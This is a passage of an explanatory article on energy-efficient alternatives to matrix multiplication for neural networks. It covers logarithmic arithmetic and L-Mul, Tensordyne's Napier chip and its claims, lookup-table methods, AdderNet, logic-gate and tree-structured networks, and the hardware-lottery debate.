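Logarithms also make good use of a small number of bits, because the ratio between neighboring values is always the same. Tensordyne, a start-up that designs chips around this arithmetic, calculates in a white paper that rounding to a 4-bit logarithmic format causes an error of at most 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for a 4-bit floating-point format.

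The difficulty is addition, which a dot product needs as often as multiplication. To add 2^a and 2^b, where a is the larger exponent, the chip has to find the exponent of the sum:

```
2^a + 2^b        = 2^a × (1 + 2^(b-a))
log2(2^a + 2^b)  = a + log2(1 + 2^(b-a))
```

To add 8 and 2, a chip starts with their exponents, 3 and 1. It adds a correction of log2(1 + 2⁻²) = log2(1.25), or about 0.322, to the larger exponent, which gives 3.322, the exponent for 10. Computing that correction exactly takes an exponential and a logarithm, each of which requires far more computation than the multiplication the chip avoided.

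One remedy is to store the corrections in a table. The correction is 1 when the two numbers are equal and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, so the table can stop where the correction rounds to zero. About 36 entries are enough with three binary digits after the point in each exponent, but ten digits require nearly 12,000, and a chip with thousands of adders would need thousands of copies of the table. Subtraction is harder because its correction, log2(1 - 2^(b-a)), falls without limit as the two numbers approach each other, so a tiny rounding error in either exponent can greatly change the result.

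Most recent designs therefore multiply in logarithms but add in ordinary numbers. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has described a way to convert between the two with few multiplications, by grouping products whose exponents have the same fractional part. Suppose two products have the exponents 4.25 and 2.25. Their sum is (2⁴ + 2²) × 2^0.25, or 20 × 2^0.25. Multiplying by a whole power of two only shifts a number's bits, so the chip can add 16 and 4 in an ordinary adder and multiply by 2^0.25 once at the end. With three binary digits after the point, only eight fractional parts are possible, so a dot product with 4,096 terms takes eight multiplications by fixed constants instead of 4,096 multiplications.

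This kind of arithmetic can also help with training. In *LNS-Madam* (2021), Jiawei Zhao and colleagues trained vision and language networks using 8-bit logarithms, with accuracy comparable to ordinary training. They estimated that their method would use 55 percent less energy than 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

John Mitchell's 1962 approximation converts numbers to logarithms with even less computation. A floating-point number has the form (1 + F) × 2^E, where F is a fraction between 0 and 1. The number 6, for instance, is 1.5 × 2², with E = 2 and F = 0.5. Mitchell's approximation treats log2(1 + F) as F, so the logarithm of 6 becomes 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 instead of 2.585. The conversion takes almost no computation because the chip already stores E and F next to each other and can treat them as a single number. To multiply 6 by 5, it adds 2.5 and 2.25 to get 4.75, which converts back to 1.75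 × 2⁴ = 28 instead of the correct 30. The error is largest, at 11 percent, for products such as 1.5 × 1.5, where the approximation gives 2 instead of 2.25.

### L-Mul: multiplication as one integer addition

The error comes from a single missing term. The exact product of two floating-point numbers is (1 + F₁ + F₂ + F₁F₂) × 2^(E₁+E₂), and Mitchell's method leaves out F₁F₂. That term is also the expensive part, because the cost of multiplying two fractions grows with the square of their length in bits. Luo and Sun (2024), in *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models*, replace it with a small constant. Their method, L-Mul, computes:

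```
(1 + F1 + F2 + 2^-l) × 2^(E1+E2)
```

For fractions longer than four bits, l is 4, so the constant is 1/16. L-Mul then gives 29 instead of 30 for 6 × 5, and 17 instead of 16 for 4 × 4, where both fractions are zero. The errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products. In hardware, one integer adder can compute everything except the sign, because any overflow from the fractions carries into the exponent.

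Luo and Sun tested the method on finished models without retraining them. They replaced the matrix products in attention and compared the benchmark scores with those from 16-bit arithmetic and two 8-bit formats:

| Arithmetic used in attention | Mistral 7B, average of 7 tests | Llama 3.1 8B, average of 7 tests | School mathematics, average of 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16-bit | 69.83 | 74.24 | 58.17 |
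| L-Mul | 69.93 | 74.00 | 58.52 |
| Ordinary, 8-bit with 3-bit fractions | 69.55 | 73.40 | 57.92 |
| Ordinary, 8-bit with 2-bit fractions | 68.97 | 71.86 | 55.47 |

The loss of accuracy is negligible, and L-Mul does slightly better than either 8-bit format. This gives L-Mul an advantage over ternary arithmetic, since Zhu and colleagues failed to train a model with ternary attention. But in short texts attention accounts for little of the computation. Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 wide, so by the ratio in How To Scale Your Model, attention accounts for about a ninth of the arithmetic in its matrix products at 4,096 tokens. Luo and Sun estimate that L-Mul would save 80 percent of the energy in that part, which would be about 9 percent overall.

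"Addition Is All You Need for Energy-Efficient Language Models" reports only one experiment in which L-Mul replaced every multiplication. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 scored 37.9 percent with L-Mul and 36.1 percent with ordinary 8-bit multiplication. Both versions also kept their running totals in 8 bits, which is much less precise than usual. With the 2-bit-fraction format, the score fell to 8.0 percent. The comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned with 16-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using L-Mul instead of normal practice. The result does show that a small model can adapt to L-Mul during fine-tuning. Training a model from the start with L-Mul would be a much harder test.

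All of these accuracy results come from simulations on NVIDIA GPUs, which have no circuit for L-Mul and gain no speed from it. Luo and Sun calculated the energy savings from a widely used set of figures that Mark Horowitz, a chip designer at Stanford, published in 2014. By those figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and adding two 32-bit integers takes 0.1. A dot product also has to add each result to a running total, which takes 0.9 picojoules either way. Replacing the multiplication with an integer addition therefore cuts the energy per term from 4.6 to 1.0 picojoules, a saving of 78 percent. For 16-bit numbers the saving is 70 percent. The calculation leaves out the energy for moving data and controlling the chip.

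Many chips now run models in 8 bits or fewer, so L-Mul should also be compared with 8-bit multiplication. Luo and Sun put an 8-bit floating-point multiplication at 0.25 to 0.4 picojoules and a 16-bit L-Mul at about 0.06. If both add their results to a 16-bit total at 0.4 picojoules, L-Mul saves roughly 30 to 40 percent per term. By their count, 8-bit L-Mul needs 157 logic gates, a rough measure of circuit size, and ordinary 8-bit multiplication needs about 300. Multiplying shorter fractions takes little energy and circuitry anyway, so L-Mul saves less as quantization reduces the number of bits.

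### Tensordyne's Napier chip

The largest commercial bet on logarithmic arithmetic is Napier, a chip for inference in data centres. Tensordyne (2026) announced the chip on June 15 and said it had taped out, meaning that the finished design had been sent to the factory. The company was formerly called Recogni and made chips for driver assistance. It developed Napier with Broadcom, and TSMC is manufacturing the chip on its 3-nanometre process.

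The chip multiplies in logarithms and adds in ordinary numbers, converting between them with a corrected form of Mitchell's approximation. Tensordyne's first chip, a 7-nanometre prototype, used the uncorrected form, so developers had to train models with the errors in place for the networks to compensate. Tensordyne considers this too expensive for today's large models. Its patented correction reduces the error to below 0.08 percent, close to the precision of 16-bit floating point. According to the white paper, this makes retraining unnecessary, and the company has checked the arithmetic by emulating it bit for bit on models as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Gilles Backhus, a co-founder, says in SiliconANGLE's *logarithmic math accelerates enterprise AI inference* (2026) that users won't notice the logarithms, but XPU.pub expects in *Tensordyne Napier* that customers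 will have to adapt their models.

According to the white paper, the direct benefit is that the same amount of computation needs a third of the chip area and a fifth of the power. HotHardware's *Tensordyne Claims 8x AI Efficiency Boost Over NVIDIA Using Logarithmic Math* reports the company's figure that a 16-bit addition takes 1/22 of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, the same ratio as in Horowitz's figures. The savings for the whole chip are much smaller because it also has to convert numbers, add up products and move data.

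Tensordyne uses the area it saves for memory. Each chip has 256 megabytes of SRAM, the fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. That is five times as much as NVIDIA's Blackwell has, according to ServeTheHome's *Tensordyne Napier AI processor announced with logarithmic math*. Each chip also has 144 gigabytes of slower memory in the same package. Seventy-two chips form a pod, and four pods fit in a rack that draws up to 120 kilowatts. Tensordyne claims that such a rack produces up to 17 times as many tokens per watt and 13 times as many tokens per second as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems.

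Arithmetic explains little of that difference. A Napier rack can do 608 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. A 72-chip NVIDIA Blackwell rack can do 360 quadrillion, based on XPU.pub's figure of 5 quadrillion per chip. The ratio is only 1.7, and it is about the same per watt because both racks use roughly 120 kilowatts. Part of this advantage comes from Napier's newer manufacturing process. The Napier rack also reads its main memory about 2.4 times as fast, using NVIDIA's figure of 8 terabytes per second for each Blackwell chip. Neither ratio is close to 13, so most of the claimed advantage has to come from keeping the chips busier.

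Much of the white paper's argument is accordingly about connections between chips. In its example, the chips running a model with 2 trillion parameters have to exchange data 232 times for every token. At Napier's claimed delay of 1.5 microseconds per exchange, this takes about 0.35 milliseconds. At the 10 microseconds or more that Tensordyne attributes to NVIDIA's connections, it takes at least 2.3 milliseconds, which would limit a single user to some 430 tokens per second however fast the arithmetic was. Tensordyne also calculates that Blackwell chips reach only a little over 10 percent of their peak arithmetic speed when reading prompts for DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model. Logarithms may have freed space on the chip for better connections and more memory, but a company using ordinary multipliers could also improve its connections and memory.

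Published versions of the efficiency claim also vary. Hardwareluxx's *Tensordyne Napier* reports that a pod matches a whole Blackwell rack on a fifth of the power, which makes it 5 times as efficient. The same article gives 30 megawatts for a data centre of Napier racks and 240 for an equivalent one with Blackwell, a factor of 8. Telkom University's *Tensordyne claims massive speed and power improvement over Nvidia* (2026) reports that a pod runs large models four times as fast on a fifth of the power, a factor of 20. Different models and speeds per user could explain the spread, but a single figure such as 17 means little unless both are stated.

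As of December 2026, these figures are projections, not measurements from a working Napier chip. According to a note in the white paper, which draws on NVIDIA results from August 2026, they are based on modelling and simulation, and the company will verify them once it has silicon. Tensordyne lists starting high-volume manufacturing as a 2026 milestone, and Hardwareluxx reports that the company expects its first chips around the end of the year and complete systems from mid-2027. The 7-nanometre prototype is better evidence that the arithmetic works in silicon. Tensordyne cites outside case studies in which the prototype was 7 to 30 times as energy-efficient as chips from NVIDIA, Qualcomm and others, but the prototype ran much smaller models.

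By the time Napier systems go on sale, they will also have to compete with NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips. XPU.pub puts each Rubin chip at 17.5 quadrillion operations per second, so a 72-chip rack would have about twice the peak arithmetic speed of a Napier rack, though it would use more power. Napier doesn't train models, so even if it meets every target, it would make running models cheaper without directly reducing the cost of training them.

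### MADDNESS: reading products from a table

A lookup table can replace a group of multiplications at once. *Multiplying Matrices Without Multiplying* (Blalock and Guttag, 2021) introduced MADDNESS, the best-known method of this kind. It builds on product quantization, an older technique for searching large databases. Before the layer runs, the method chooses a few typical patterns, or prototypes, for each short piece of the layer's input, multiplies them by the corresponding weights and stores the results.

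Take a layer with four inputs, whose weights for one output are 2, 1, -1 and 3. The method splits the inputs into two pairs and, in this small example, uses two prototypes for each:

```
inputs 1 and 2 (weights 2, 1)       inputs 3 and 4 (weights -1, 3)

prototype     stored product        prototype     stored product
 (1, 0)             2                (0, 1)             3
 (3, 2)             8                (4, 2)             2
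```

The chip then receives the inputs 2.8, 2.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first pair is close to (3, 2), so the chip reads 8 from the table. The second is close to (0, 1), so it reads 3. It adds the two to get 11, while the exact answer is 10.2. A layer with more outputs has more tables, but the chip still matches each piece to a prototype only once.

Finding the closest prototype would normally require multiplications to measure distances. MADDNESS instead uses hashing, a quick rule that puts similar pieces into the same bucket. In the example, the rule could be to choose the second prototype whenever the first number of the pair is at least 2. The full method has 16 buckets per piece and finds the right one with four such comparisons, arranged as a decision tree. Each comparison tests whether one number in the piece is below a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. Blalock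 and Guttag use sample inputs to choose which numbers to test and the thresholds, so that the pieces in each bucket are as alike as possible. They first set each prototype to the average of its bucket, then adjust all the prototypes together to reproduce the samples more closely.

The number 16 suits ordinary processors because sixteen stored products of one byte each fit into a single register, where one instruction can look up many values at once. Adding bytes can overflow, which would normally force the program to use 16-bit numbers and halve its speed. To avoid this, MADDNESS averages pairs of values, then pairs of those averages, and corrects for the small bias that rounding introduces.

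Blalock and Guttag report that, on one thread of a laptop processor, the method often runs 100 times faster than exact multiplication and 10 times faster than earlier approximate methods. In one test, they replaced the last layer of an image classifier, which turns 512 activations into scores for 10 or 100 kinds of object. Compressing the activations from 2,048 bytes to eight 4-bit codes gave a roughly 100-fold speedup. At that setting, the program made 32 comparisons and 80 table lookups for 10 outputs, instead of 5,120 multiply-accumulates. With virtually the same accuracy as exact multiplication, the method was still more than 10 times faster.

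The weights must be known in advance because the tables contain products with them. With eight pieces and 16 prototypes each, building the tables takes as much multiplication as processing 128 rows of input exactly, so the method saves work only if many more rows then use the same tables. That is easy to achieve with the fixed weights of a finished model, but attention would need new tables for every text. MADDNESS also needs sample inputs that resemble the real ones, or the prototypes won't fit.

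The method is also harder to use in training, because the weights change at every step, so the tables go out of date, and because hashing blocks the usual corrections for the same reason that ternary rounding does. Blalock and Guttag acknowledge this and present the method as most promising for inference. They did not test it on GPUs or complete networks.

*Stella Nera* (2023), by Jannis Schönleber and colleagues, addressed some of these gaps. The team designed an accelerator whose circuits follow decision trees and add up table entries, and found a way to approximate the missing corrections so that a network could adapt to the tables. A small image classifier using this method reached about 92.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The team calculated that the accelerator would be 25 times as energy-efficient as one with ordinary multipliers made by the same manufacturing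 process. This is promising for small vision models, but CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, so it gives little indication of how the errors would affect a large language model. The network still learns using ordinary arithmetic, so the method again saves energy only during inference.

### Tables made from activations

Researchers working on language models have found more use for lookup tables by reversing the roles, so that the tables hold sums of activations and the weights select the entries. If each weight is a single bit representing -1 or +1, a group of four weights can have only 16 patterns. The program can compute the sum of four activations under every pattern. With activations 4, 1, -3 and 5, the pattern +, -, +, + gives 4 - 1 - 3 + 5 = 5. The program then uses each output's four weight bits to look up the right sum. For each group of four activations in a layer with 4,096 outputs,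 16 precomputed sums and 4,096 lookups replace 16,384 multiply-accumulates. Only eight of the sums need calculating, because reversing all four signs reverses the sign of the result.

When weights have more than one bit, the program splits each weight into single bits, does a lookup for every bit and combines the results. 2-bit weights therefore take half as many lookups as 4-bit weights. Unlike MADDNESS, this method doesn't replace the activations with approximate patterns. Apart from any rounding of the table entries, the only loss of accuracy comes from quantizing the weights, which developers often do anyway to save memory. The program builds its tables from new activations every time, so it doesn't need sample inputs either. But it depends on weights with few bits, so it can't be used for ordinary attention.

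*LUT-GEMM* (2022), by Gunho Park and colleagues, applied the idea to GPUs. Standard software converts quantized weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, a step that table lookup avoids. On one GPU, the 175-billion-parameter model OPT with 3-bit weights generated text 2.1 times as fast using LUT-GEMM as it did using OPTQ, an earlier quantization method.

*T-MAC* (2024), by Jianyu Wei and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere, did the same for CPUs, which lack tensor cores and spend much of their time unpacking small weights. It was up to four times as fast as llama.cpp and used up to 70 percent less energy. A 3-billion-parameter BitNet model generated 71 tokens per second on eight cores of an Apple M2 Ultra and 11 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card. Microsoft's own CPU software for BitNet builds on this method. These results were measured on hardware that people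 already own, so they are stronger evidence of a practical saving than the projections for new chips. However, they apply to CPUs, where matrix multiplication gets the least help from specialised circuits.

*SAIL* (2025), by Jingyao Zhang and colleagues, would go further by doing the lookups inside a processor's on-chip memory, which reduces data movement as well as arithmetic. They report speedups of up to 10.7 times over an ARM server processor in simulation. All three systems are for inference, since training would still need full-sized latent weights.

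### AdderNet: comparing instead of multiplying

An earlier attempt to replace multiplication with addition changed what the layer computes. In *AdderNet* (2020), Hanting Chen and colleagues treated the dot product as a measure of how well the input matches a pattern stored in the weights. Adding up the absolute differences between each input and its weight also measures this. For inputs 2, -1 and 3 and weights 1, 0 and 2, each absolute difference is 1, so the total is 3. The layer reverses the sign and outputs -3, so that closer matches score higher and a perfect match scores 0.

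An existing network can't simply switch to this measure, because its weights were learned for dot products. Chen and colleagues had to train new networks and change the training method. The exact correction for an absolute difference gives only the direction of the difference, not its size, so they used the full difference between input and weight instead. They also set separate learning rates for different layers. Their version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly identified 74.9 percent of the pictures in the ImageNet test, compared with 76.2 percent for the ordinary version. They kept ordinary multiplication in the first and last layers and in normalization.

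AdderNet therefore makes inference more efficient, but only on a chip designed to compute absolute differences. Training still requires multiplication because the correction for each weight is the difference between input and weight, multiplied by the error signal from the next layer.

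## The case that better primitives never had a fair trial: logic gates, tree-structured layers and the hardware lottery

No company has much reason to build a chip for AdderNet until popular models need one. Some researchers think many ideas have stalled because they lacked suitable hardware, and that better primitives than matrix multiplication may have lost without a proper test. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this argument and supplied most of its historical examples.

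### The hardware lottery

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, by 1963. By 1989 they were using it to train convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small filters over them. Yet deep networks were widely accepted only some three decades later, and Hooker puts the delay down largely to hardware. Ordinary processors fetched data from memory through a single channel, and matrix products soon filled it. Companies built parallel machines for AI in the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine, but designed them for the logic-based programs that most AI researchers were then writing. GPUs, which were developed for video games, happened to be good at matrix products. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team managed the same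 task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Neural networks now have the suitable hardware they once lacked, but unusual designs are at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image classifier designed to better track how the parts of an object fit together. Two engineers reported in 2019 that its operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

Hooker argues that specialised chips make it more expensive to find out whether anything other than matrix multiplication works better. She doesn't claim that capsule networks would have won on other chips, and admits that such questions are hard to answer. She even calls matrix multiplication a safe target for chipmakers because it is "here to stay".

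In 2025 Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg described a feedback loop in Computer Architecture Today. Chips run matrix products fast, so researchers rewrite their problems as chains of them. The resulting models succeed, so chipmakers specialise further. Financial incentives strengthen the loop, because a company with a thousand idle AI chips will favour research that can use them. The growing lead of NVIDIA's tensor cores over the other parts of its chips fits this description.

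They would prefer to make the winning chips more general and programmable, as a middle path between funding many exotic machines and relying entirely on the current kind. Their precedent is the GPU, which NVIDIA had made flexible enough for scientific computing before neural networks needed it. They also point to YouTube's video-processing chip, whose designers hardwired only the computationally heavy steps that rarely change. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, adds a warning from the history of supercomputers. The STAR machine relied so heavily on circuits for long lists of numbers that setting them up took most of its running time. The Cray-1 balanced those circuits with fast ordinary arithmetic and was a commercial success.

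However, replacing some of a chip's multiply-accumulators with more flexible circuits makes today's models slower or more expensive to run, and the benefit may never come. Whether the change is worth the risk depends on how promising the neglected primitives are.

### Networks of logic gates

A logic gate takes two bits and outputs one. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. There are four possible pairs of input bits and two possible outputs for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced networks in which every unit is one of these gates. Each unit's two inputs come from randomly chosen units in the previous layer. This wiring stays fixed, and training determines only which gate each unit should be.

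Gates have the same problem as ternary weights. A bit can't change slightly, so the usual training method has nothing to work with. Petersen and colleagues replace each gate during training with a formula that accepts any number from 0 to 1, which it treats as the probability that the bit is 1. With inputs a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, three of the sixteen formulas give:

```
AND    a × b                  0.18
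OR     a + b - a × b          0.92
XOR    a + b - 2 × a × b      0.74
```

When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give the same outputs as the real gates. For example, the XOR of two ones is 1 + 1 - 2 = 0.

Each unit also stores 16 adjustable numbers, which softmax turns into shares for the 16 gates. The unit outputs the average of the gates' formulas, weighted by those shares. If a unit is 70 percent XOR, 20 percent OR and 10 percent AND, its output in the example is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.72. Training can now adjust the shares gradually, and most units end up with nearly all their weight on one gate.

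After training, the program keeps only the most likely gate in each unit, here XOR, and feeds the network plain bits. With inputs 1 and 0, the unit outputs 1. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this conversion lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percent. The network divides its final bits into ten groups, one for each digit, and predicts the digit whose group has the most ones.

The finished network has no weights and does no arithmetic apart from that count. Four bits are enough to record which gate a unit is, and a program can regenerate the random wiring from a single number. An ordinary CPU runs gates efficiently because one instruction can apply the same gate to 64 images at once. On one CPU thread, a network of 384,000 gates took 7 microseconds per digit and got 98.47 percent right. An ordinary neural network with 22.6 million weights took 2.2 milliseconds per digit and got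 98.40 percent right.

Training is much less efficient. The computer has to evaluate all sixteen formulas for every unit, and most of them contain a multiplication. A network of 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on one GPU and reached only 62 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 images. Petersen and colleagues also had to estimate the speed of their largest networks, because compile time with standard compilers grew with the square of the program's length.

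Two years later, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, adapted the idea to images by sliding small trees of gates across the picture, as a convolutional network does with its filters. In the earlier networks, each gate shrank the training correction to between a tenth and a fifth of its size, so less than a ten-thousandth was left after six layers. To reduce this loss, they start every gate with a 90 percent share for passing on its first input. Without the new starting values, the accuracy of one model dropped from 85.0 to 76.2 percent. They also wrote their own GPU software, which trains up to 200 times faster per gate.

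| Gate network | Gates | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Time per image on an FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, largest | 5.1 million | 62.1% | not measured |
| 2024, small | 0.4 million | 60.4% | 9 ns |
| 2024, medium | 3.1 million | 71.0% | 9 ns |
| 2024, base | 16.0 million | 80.2% | 24 ns |
| 2024, large | 28.9 million | 85.0% | not measured |
| 2024, largest | 61.0 million | 86.3% | not measured |

The best earlier network to match the largest model's accuracy used binary weights and needs 1.78 billion gates, 29 times as many. An older FPGA design takes 45.6 microseconds per image, and the base model matches its accuracy while running 1,900 times faster. Much of this speed comes from turning the whole network into a circuit. The bits of an image pass from gate to gate, and the chip never fetches a weight from memory. But a larger network needs a larger chip, whereas a GPU can run any model that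 fits in its memory.

### From gates to learned tables

A two-input gate is equivalent to a lookup table with four entries, one for each pair of bits. Larger tables can do more, and FPGAs consist largely of tables with about six inputs, or 64 entries. Petersen's method can't train tables that large because it needs a separate number for every possible function, and even four inputs allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions.

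Gerlach, Våge and colleagues (2025), in *WARP-LUTs*, describe a function by a short formula instead. If bits are written as -1 and +1, any two-input gate is the sign of c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, for suitable values of the four constants. For XOR, for example, c₃ is -1 and the other constants are 0. A unit therefore needs four trainable numbers instead of 16, and a four-input table needs 16 instead of 65,536. On CIFAR-10, their version of Petersen's 2022 design had a quarter of the trainable numbers, took about a third of the time per training step and reached a similar accuracy. They tested only two-input gates and left larger tables and models with around a billion parameters to future work.

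*LL-ViT* (Nag, Bacellar and colleagues, 2025) puts learned tables inside a vision transformer, a transformer used for images. It keeps attention and its matrix products but replaces the two dense layers that follow with two layers of tables. A last step adds a stored number to the output for every table that gives a 1, which takes no multiplication. The model scored 95.5 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.4 percent for the ordinary 8-bit version. The table model was 62 percent smaller and, in the paper's estimates for an FPGA, used 1.9 times less energy and was 1.3 times faster.

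In the team's breakdown of one transformer layer, tables cut the energy for the part they replaced from 189 to 29 microjoules. Attention and the dense layers that feed it used 149 microjoules before and after, so even tables that used no energy would have reduced the layer's total by a factor of only 2.3.

Tables also tolerate memory errors better than floating-point weights. Radiation, heat or low voltage can flip bits in a chip's memory. In an ordinary 32-bit weight, one flip in the exponent can change 0.5 into about 10³⁸, which ruins every result the weight contributes to. A flip in a six-input table only changes one of its 64 entries from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) tested this on a benchmark for very small devices and found that table networks stayed accurate at error rates where floating-point models failed. They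 recommend such networks for uses like medical implants, but concede that nobody has yet shown how to replace a large convolutional network or transformer entirely with tables.

### A tree in place of a dense layer

Fast feedforward networks keep ordinary weights but use very few of them for each input. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Fast Feedforward Networks*, start from the observation that in a very wide layer, only a small share of the neurons matters for any one input. They arrange the neurons as a tree so that the network can find the relevant ones quickly. Their later language model uses this simple version:

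```
                 neuron 0
            ≤ 0 /        \ > 0
         neuron 1        neuron 2
          /    \          /    \
         3      4        5      6
```

Neuron 0 takes the dot product of the input with its weights. If the result is positive, neuron 2 is next; otherwise, neuron 1 is. That neuron does the same, and so on to the bottom of the tree. Only the neurons on this path contribute to the layer's output, so the tree uses three of its seven neurons.

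Each level of the tree has twice as many neurons as the one before it, but adds only one neuron to an input's path. With 12 levels there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 neurons, and each input uses 12 of them, or 0.3 percent. In a model 768 wide, every neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so a dense layer with 4,095 neurons does about 6.3 million multiply-accumulates per token. The tree does 18,432, or 341 times fewer.

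The saving applies only to inference. A hard choice between two branches blocks the training corrections, so during training the original design computes both branches at every split and mixes their results. As training goes on, the choices become more decisive, and each neuron at the bottom learns mostly from the inputs that reach it, on average one in 2,048 for this tree. Belcak and Wattenhofer warn that a tree with too many branches can overfit, because each part sees too few examples.

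*Exponentially Faster Language Modeling* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2023) used the tree to replace the wide layers of BERT, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it. After two days of training on one GPU, the new model matched the original BERT's average score of 83.0 on seven of eight standard language tasks. On the eighth, CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored 35.1 against BERT's 51.3. Shallower trees lost less on that task, so the tree's savings in computation did reduce quality somewhat.

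They measured how much faster the tree was than a dense layer with 4,095 neurons:

| Comparison | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Count of operations | 341 |
| CPU, similar basic code for both | up to 255 |
| CPU, tree against the fastest dense code | 78 |
| GPU, simple custom code for both | 118 |
| GPU, tree against the fastest dense code | 3.15 |

These figures cover only the layer, not the whole model. They are the best measurement of the hardware lottery among these experiments, because the operation count is the same in every row and only the chip and the software differ. On the GPU, the tree loses nearly all of its advantage once the dense layer can use expert-optimised code. Belcak and Wattenhofer attribute this to missing software, because no standard library supports their operation and writing a fast version takes knowledge of the chip's memory system that manufacturers often keep secret.

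Better software would probably not recover the full factor of 341, because the tree also gives up the reuse of data that makes matrix products efficient. The test used 16,384 tokens at a time. A dense layer uses each weight for all of them, but a neuron at the bottom of the tree processes only eight on average. An H100 has to use each weight about 300 times before arithmetic becomes the limit, so on the lower levels a GPU would spend most of its time waiting for memory. Moving data takes time and energy on any chip with separate memory, so this disadvantage does not come from chipmakers' design choices.

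The tree should help most when a model generates text for one user, because weights read from memory aren't reused across tokens in that case anyway. Reading 12 neurons instead of 4,095 would then cut memory traffic for the wide layers 341-fold, even on current GPUs. Belcak and Wattenhofer calculate that a tree, "if trainable", could replace GPT-3's layers of 49,152 neurons and use only 16 neurons per token, but they did not train such a model.

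### The bitter lesson

The article in Computer Architecture Today also sets out the standard reply. Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning reinforcement learning researcher, argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that the methods that scale best with computing power win. If so, matrix multiplication did not succeed by luck alone, because neural networks kept improving as developers gave them more computation. Using one kind of chip is then an advantage, because every improvement to that chip or its software helps the whole field.

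The history of neural networks fits both accounts. They did badly for decades on unsuitable hardware, as Hooker says, and scaled once they had GPUs, as Sutton would expect. Separating a network's speed from how much it improves with size helps tell the accounts apart. Speed depends on the chip, but improvement with size mostly doesn't, so researchers can measure it for logic-gate networks by simulating them on a GPU, if slowly. If gate networks improved as steeply as ordinary ones but ran slowly on GPUs, better hardware could make them competitive. If they stopped improving even at sizes researchers can already train, a new chip would make them faster but no more accurate.

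The CIFAR-10 results point slightly towards the second possibility. Going from 16.0 to 28.9 million gates reduced errors by 24 percent. Roughly doubling the number of gates, to 61 million, reduced them by only 9 percent, and this largest network still made three times as many errors as the ordinary vision transformer that Nag and colleagues used for comparison. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* and found that accuracy levelled off as they widened the networks. The added trees of gates were increasingly similar to each other. Quadrupling the width reduced the average difference between two trees from 3.05 to 1.86 on their scale.

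But they also found that accuracy improved when they divided the trees into groups and let a small circuit of gates choose one group for each image. The trees then became more varied as the network grew. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar remedy for depth. Adding layers had reduced accuracy, which the paper traces to the 16 numbers per gate in Petersen's training method. With a more compact description of each gate, accuracy on CIFAR-100, the 100-category version of CIFAR, remained stable, and training took 8.5 times fewer steps.

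These findings count against the simplest version of the hardware lottery, because the obstacle was a flaw in the method, and researchers fixed it on ordinary GPUs. But they are also what one would expect if the idea had been neglected, since Petersen and colleagues published the original method in 2022 and a basic flaw in it went unfixed for three years. Ordinary deep networks had the same problem with vanishing corrections until researchers added connections that let signals skip layers.

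Language is the more important test, and very few people have tried it. In *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent network of 1.5 million gates that translates from English to German, using an ordinary table of numbers to represent the words. On BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, the network got 5.00 with the formulas used in training and 4.39 after conversion to plain gates. A standard GRU got 5.41 and a simpler recurrent network 4.59. Practical translation systems score several times higher than any of these. The experiment was also small, with sentences of at most 16 words and about seven hours of training on a gaming graphics card. Gates did much worse with pieces of words than with whole words, which is a bad sign because modern language models process pieces of words.

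More encouragingly, across a range of sizes, the gate network's training accuracy rose with its number of gates almost as steeply as the GRU's did with its number of parameters. This is the right kind of measurement for choosing between the two accounts, but it covers networks with at most 50 million units, it uses training accuracy, and a GRU is far from the best competitor. A convincing test would train gate or tree-structured language models at several sizes, up to perhaps a billion parameters, and compare them with transformers that had the same training budget. As late as November 2026, *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) listed the main extensions of gate networks as image recognition, recurrent networks, regression and time series, and did not include large language models.

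Both accounts seem partly right, because hardware didn't stop developers from adopting the idea behind the tree, but it probably influenced which version they chose. Mixture-of-experts models also run only some of their neurons for each input, but they select whole blocks of neurons, so the chip still computes ordinary matrix products. Belcak and Wattenhofer report that their trees can be up to six times faster than such mixtures.

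### Getting a new primitive to market

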